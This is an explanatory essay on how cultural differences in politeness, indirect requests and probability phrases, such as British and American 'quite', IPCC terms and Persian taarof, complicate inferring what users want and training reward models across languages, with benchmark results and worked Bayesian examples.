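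Comparing British and American English is also not enough for most developers, because the evaluators whose comments train a model may speak another variety. In Levshina's data, the share of uses of "quite" that came before an either-or adjective such as "wrong", where it means "completely", ranged from 19% in Singapore to 32% in Pakistan.

All of this is an extrapolation from the experiments. Machino and colleagues measured how people interpret remarks but trained no reward model. Like most tests of the Rational Speech Acts model, theirs involved only listeners, so it did not check whether the fitted speaker model predicts the words British and American speakers choose.

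A large language model might already have learned some of these habits from its training text. Zhao found in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduce key effects from research on modelling politeness, but overuse distancing strategies such as hedging. The study tested how models speak, and only in English. A model that produces convincing politeness may still misjudge how much to discount it in a particular user's complaint.

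### "Very likely" in 17 languages

Words for probability are vague in the same way as words for degree, and researchers have tested them on far more people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues asked people in 24 countries what they thought the panel meant by these phrases.

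*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study that collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound. In every sample, they placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A 2014 Mother Jones article, *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming*, put the public's average estimate for "very unlikely" at 41%.

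An average like that may describe hardly anyone. If 60% of readers took the phrase to mean 10% and the other 40% misread it as 87%, the average would also be about 41%. Careless answers alone would pull the average towards 50%, because a phrase defined near the end of the scale leaves much more room to err towards the middle than away from it.

The study also tested whether putting the numbers in the text would reduce misunderstanding. One group read the sentences as the panel prints them, with the phrases defined in a separate table. The other read sentences that included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of the first group understood the phrases as the panel intended, compared with 40% of the second. Including the numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages.

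Even with the definition printed next to the phrase, 60% of people still misjudged it. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that some people may have let their own views of the climate influence their estimates, although the instructions asked them not to. A listener who applies Bayes' rule also interprets words partly through prior beliefs.

Culture can still matter despite the common shift towards 50%. *Lost in translation?*, an earlier comparison of two countries, found that British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the panel's meanings, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more among themselves. A single correction for everyone would fix only the shared part of the error.

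Budescu also describes an attempt to fit the definitions to how the public uses the phrases. He and other colleagues set new ranges using the probabilities that the American participants attached to the phrases in daily life, then rescored the British and Australian answers. About 40% fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. The improvement shows that ranges based on ordinary usage in one English-speaking country can carry over to others. However, most answers still fell outside the new ranges, and the result comes from the same survey, so it is not an independent replication.

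A chat assistant could use the same remedy and ask a user who finds an answer "quite boring" to add a score out of ten. This would avoid the problem of differing thresholds for "quite", but the scores would still reflect differences in how people use a ten-point scale. Machino and colleagues had to remove such differences from their slider ratings before they could compare the two countries.

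## Persian ritual politeness, and reward models tested across languages

A listener who misjudges "quite" gets the strength of a complaint wrong but still recognises it as a complaint. The Persian custom of *taarof* poses a harder problem because it can lead people to say the opposite of what they want, such as offering things they don't expect anyone to accept or turning down things they would like.

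### "Be my guest"

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) gives the example of an Iranian taxi driver who says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

A literal listener would conclude that the driver prefers giving the ride away to being paid, so the weight w on receiving the fare must be zero or negative. An assistant that learned rewards this way would leave without paying. It would also become more confident in this conclusion with every ride, because drivers keep making the offer.

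A listener who knows the custom reaches a different conclusion. Suppose that 95% of drivers want the fare and make the offer on 60% of rides, while the few who really don't want it make the offer on 90%. Then

P(wants the fare | "be my guest") = (0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.93

The driver's words barely move the probability from 0.95. The passenger knows that the driver wants the money because drivers generally do.

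Repeating an offer can reveal more about whether a guest is hungry. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third time. Suppose a hungry guest refuses each of the first two offers with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.1, while a full guest refuses each offer with probability 0.95. A host who knows the custom uses these probabilities, but a literal host assumes that a hungry guest refuses any offer with probability 0.1. Both hosts start at even odds that the guest is hungry.

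| Refusals so far | Guest is full, according to a host who knows the custom | Guest is full, according to a literal host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.91 | Over 0.99 |

A host who takes the first "no" literally clears the plates, and the hungry guest gets nothing. To avoid this, the context c in the speaker model has to include how many times the host has already offered.

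Sometimes even the final answer is a courtesy. In one of Sadr and colleagues' scenarios, a guest who is full has declined chocolate several times, and the host says "I won't take no for an answer." A polite guest now accepts, even with no intention of eating it. If hungry and full guests give the same answers all the way through, no speaker model can tell them apart, and the host has to look at whether the chocolate gets eaten. (A non-Iranian who took part in the study replied, "Excuse me? I said no!")

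### Models that answer like foreigners

Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench, a set of 450 short role-play scenarios, to test whether language models know the custom. They wrote 100 of the scenarios from academic and cultural references, used GPT-4 to create variations, and had five native speakers review the results. About 70% of the 450 call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, an employee should at first decline coffee from the boss, but a CEO who declines an employee's traditional tea may seem disrespectful.

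Each model played one of the two people. GPT-4 then judged whether the reply met the written expectation. Its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 50. Three groups of 11 people also answered 30 of the scenarios.

| | Scenarios that call for taarof (%) | Scenarios that don't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
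| Five language models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Each group had only 11 people, so the human figures are approximate, but the gap between native speakers and the models is far too large to be sampling error.

Much of the models' difficulty was in applying what they had learned. When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33.1 percentage points. Mentioning Iran in the English prompts did not have this effect, since the larger models scored about the same without it. An Iranian who writes to an assistant in English may therefore get a more literal reading than one who writes the same thing in Persian.

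A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the replies did what the custom requires. A developer who rewarded general politeness would therefore also reward polite replies that break the custom, such as the passenger thanking the driver and leaving.

Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 532 examples and tested it on 105 new scenarios. In the scenarios that call for taarof, its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 59.0% when it was trained only on good replies, and to 79.5% with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Putting 12 examples in the prompt instead of training the model raised accuracy from the same baseline to 57.6%. GPT-4 wrote some of the training examples and also judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect what GPT-4 rates as a good taarof reply.

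These experiments bear on reward inference only indirectly, because TaarofBench scores what a model says and doesn't test whether it can infer what the other person wants. The model has to begin the ritual in 44% of cases, and has to recognise a ritual remark and respond to it in only 26%. A model could learn to insist on paying taxi drivers as a fixed habit, without inferring anything about what drivers value.

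*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that the benchmark covers one very particular kind of interaction in one culture. This is a fair objection to using it as a general measure of cultural knowledge, but taarof is useful for reward inference because what people say differs so clearly from what they want.

All five models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published TaarofBench scores for newer ones. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still cites the original gap of more than 40 points. Sakhaeirad and colleagues provide newer evidence on Persian customs, but only for seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of scenarios, with a person following a custom in one and breaking it in the other. Qwen2-7B accepted 84% of the proper behaviour but rejected only 19% of the violations. It would make a poor reward model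 because it approves of most behaviour in a Persian setting, whether proper or not.

Extra training on Persian text did not fix this. Llama 3.1-8B rejected 73% of the violations, but a version with extra Persian training rejected only 30%. That version accepted more of the proper behaviour (91%, up from 63%) but did worse on both kinds of scenario combined. In TaarofBench, too, a Llama model adapted to Persian scored slightly below the original on scenarios that call for taarof.

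### Hints in Korean and English

Taarof is an extreme case of the common habit of speaking indirectly. Someone who wants a window open may say "Can you open the window?", "I wish we had some fresh air" or just "The air feels stuffy", which mentions neither the window nor a wish. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand requests at these three levels of indirectness. Each of its 57 Korean and 45 English items consists of a picture of a scene, a remark by someone in it, and four possible intentions.

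| Model | English (%) | Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82 | 78 |
| HyperCLOVA, a Korean model | 78 | 79 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 76 | 52 |
| InternVL 3.5 (8B) | 76 | 49 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that Korean indirectness is harder for models. The evidence is strong for the small open models but weak for the commercial ones. Each item counts for about two percentage points, and the Korean items are not translations of the English ones. The three commercial models did better in Korean than in English at both the lowest level of indirectness (100% against 91%) and the highest (75% against 64%), and worse only at the middle level (84% against 98%). Their overall scores in Korean may be lower only because the Korean set contains more of the hard items.

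Even when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 pictures from unrelated items, it got 73% right in English and 65% in Korean. Much of the answer must therefore be available from the remark and the four options.

When models erred, they most often took a hint as a literal description of the scene. For example, if a household robot closes the windows and the user says the air feels stuffy, a model that makes this mistake will record a fact about the air and miss the complaint.

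Criticism can be hard to recognise even when it is explicit. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, used one language model to search for remarks whose politeness another would misjudge, starting from a dataset in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble with superficially polite sarcasm, and o3-mini had trouble with firm but courteous criticism. In one generated test item, in Japanese, the speaker apologises, calls a text very confusing, and offers to say more if given more information. The search was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

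### Reward models in ten languages

An assistant that can interpret such remarks can still learn to respond impolitely if the reward model used to train it cannot interpret them. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for reward models. It covers ten cultures, each represented by a language, so Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture all count as "Arabic". The questions concern everyday customs, values, idioms and safety.

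Each of the 8,576 tests gives the reward model a question and four answers, and the model has to pick the only good one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Strong language models wrote the good answers using a reference text about the right culture, and models given a text about the wrong culture wrote the bad ones.

The best reward model, a general language model called Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%. Its scores ranged from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German, and English was among its weaker languages at 71.5%. The questions differ between languages, so these figures partly reflect how hard each set is. Questions about values were the hardest.

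CARB scores seem to predict how useful a reward model is in training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models did on cultural tasks, while scores on a benchmark translated from English explained less than 10%.

The researchers ran two further tests to see what the reward models were responding to. In the first, they edited good answers in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Changing the cultural content should change the score a lot, while rephrasing the answer or removing the name of the country should hardly matter. The better reward models followed this pattern, but the weaker models' scores often changed more with the wording, the language or the country's name than with the cultural content.

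In the second test, the question stayed in one language while the researchers translated the answer into ten. They compared the score of each translation with that of the answer in the question's own language:

consistency = exp(−k × |difference in score|)

This equals 1 if the two scores match and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by k. Consistency varied widely with the language of the question. A reward model built on Qwen3 was fairly consistent for Chinese questions but not for others, while two built on Llama and Gemma were more consistent for English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that each model is more consistent in the language that dominated its training text.

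Some drop in score is reasonable, because a person who asks in Chinese seldom wants an answer in Spanish. But that would not explain a general preference for English. A system that learns from such a reward model receives rewards or penalties unrelated to what anyone wanted.

### Criteria before the verdict

The proposed remedy, Think-as-Locals, is a generative reward model that writes criteria for a culturally suitable answer before comparing two answers. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one, plus a bonus for useful criteria. The bonus is roughly the amount by which the criteria raise the probability that the model assigns to the right verdict. If they raise it from 0.6 to 0.9, the bonus is 0.3.

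This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB. An earlier method reached 75.5% when Zhang and colleagues retrained it on comparable data, so most of the gain comes from training on cultural examples, and about three points come from the new method.

The benchmark's standard for a good answer has limits. Three student annotators, supervised by two translation experts, checked samples for every culture using reference texts and back-translation. They mostly judged whether an answer agreed with a document about a culture, which is different from asking people who live in it. They agreed with one another 72% of the time on whether the good answers were appropriate.

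In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for social situations in 19 cultures. In one case, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present. According to the researchers, the norm there is to open it in front of the group, but general reward models gave a higher score to an answer that thanked everyone warmly and saved the present for later. As with the taxi driver, the wrong answer sounded more polite and received the higher reward.

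They also had reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question from a separate benchmark, CultureForest. Picking at random scored 56.9. All seven general reward models did worse, scoring between 54.5 and 56.2. The 4-billion-parameter CRISP model scored 60.2. It learned from answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored against written norms, so it reproduces how a language model applies those norms, and its training included no direct evidence of what people in the 19 cultures prefer.

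### Free-form feedback from several cultures

All of these reward models learn from comparisons or scores. No one appears to have published an experiment that infers rewards from free-form feedback by people from several cultures and checks whether the inferences are equally accurate for each culture.

The closest study is *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a reward model on users' English and Chinese replies from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. A language model sorted the replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded most of the neutral replies and trained on the remaining 186,000. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. This suggests that a more diverse set of users helps in general, but the researchers did not compare cultures.

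Peng and colleagues' sorting rules may also work less well for some speakers than for others. About 82% of replies in a preliminary sample expressed no explicit opinion, and the rules count an interested follow-up question as approval. An indirect complaint phrased as a gentle question could therefore be counted as approval, just as polite thanks can, though the researchers did not test for this.

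### Local knowledge and individual users

One remedy is to have people from each culture interpret the feedback. The choice of people matters, since even heritage speakers scored 22 points below native speakers on TaarofBench. Local annotators can say what a remark usually means in their community, but not what a particular user meant by it. The native speakers also agreed with one another only 88% of the time.

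Local preferences then need their own model, or the majority's preferences will override them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate reward model for a cultural group and uses a global one to decide which of the group's preferences to learn from and how strongly. The preferences it emphasises often concern tone, style and depth of explanation. These models capture what a group prefers, but a system also needs to know how the group expresses its preferences.

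Another approach is to write down the local norms before answering. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained one language model to state the norms that apply to a situation, then gave those norms to a second model, which answered. On a test called SafeWorld, 76.8% of the answers reflected a relevant norm, compared with 52.4% without this help and 58.8% when the researchers trained the answering model directly. The first model's special training may not be essential, since Claude Opus 5.5 reached 84.3% in the same role without it. Two people who checked answers to 50 scenarios also rated an untrained norm writer with a few examples slightly higher than the trained one (75% against 73%).

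The same method could supply a speaker model for each culture. Before interpreting "be my guest", a system would write that Iranian drivers often offer a free ride as a courtesy. The advantage over storing this knowledge only in a network's weights is that a user can read the sentence and correct it.

The system might wrongly apply the norm to everyone of the same nationality. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their reward model to make assumptions about individuals based on cultural identity, but some of the data already contain such assumptions. One of the good answers in CARB says that Chinese people value collectivism and harmony, and a reward model passes the test of cultural content by lowering its score when the answer says "individualism" instead. A system trained on such answers might poorly serve a Chinese user who wants advice on living more independently.

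A model's reply can also rest on a made-up norm. In one TaarofBench scenario, a woman offers to share her lunch with a co-worker. GPT-4o declined on the grounds that sharing food would be inappropriate in Iran "especially given our genders". Declining at first is good taarof, but the custom has nothing to do with gender here. A reward based only on the reply would reinforce the stereotype along with the polite refusal.

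A system can use cultural knowledge more safely as a starting point that a person's own behaviour can overturn. Suppose 70% of users from some country decline a first offer out of politeness, and the rest mean what they say. An assistant offers its help again, and the user replies "I said no." If polite refusers would say this 5% of the time and direct ones 60%, then

P(polite refuser | "I said no") = (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.16

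One reply has largely outweighed the user's nationality as evidence. If the assistant had started with a probability of 1, no reply could have changed that probability.

The consequences of a mistake matter too. If a driver sincerely offers a free ride and the passenger insists on paying, the passenger loses only the fare. An assistant that treats "no" as a formality and buys something anyway has ignored an explicit refusal. An assistant that knows about taarof therefore has good reason to repeat an offer, but not to act without an answer.

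Asking the user avoids guessing from nationality, and Sadr and colleagues recommend letting users control how a system adapts to them. But the timing and wording of the question matter. "Are you sure?" is part of the ritual, and a polite guest will answer yes. A general question about speaking style may not work either, because Persian speakers learn taarof through years of practice rather than as explicit rules. They could more easily answer a practical question in advance, such as whether the assistant should offer a second time when they decline.
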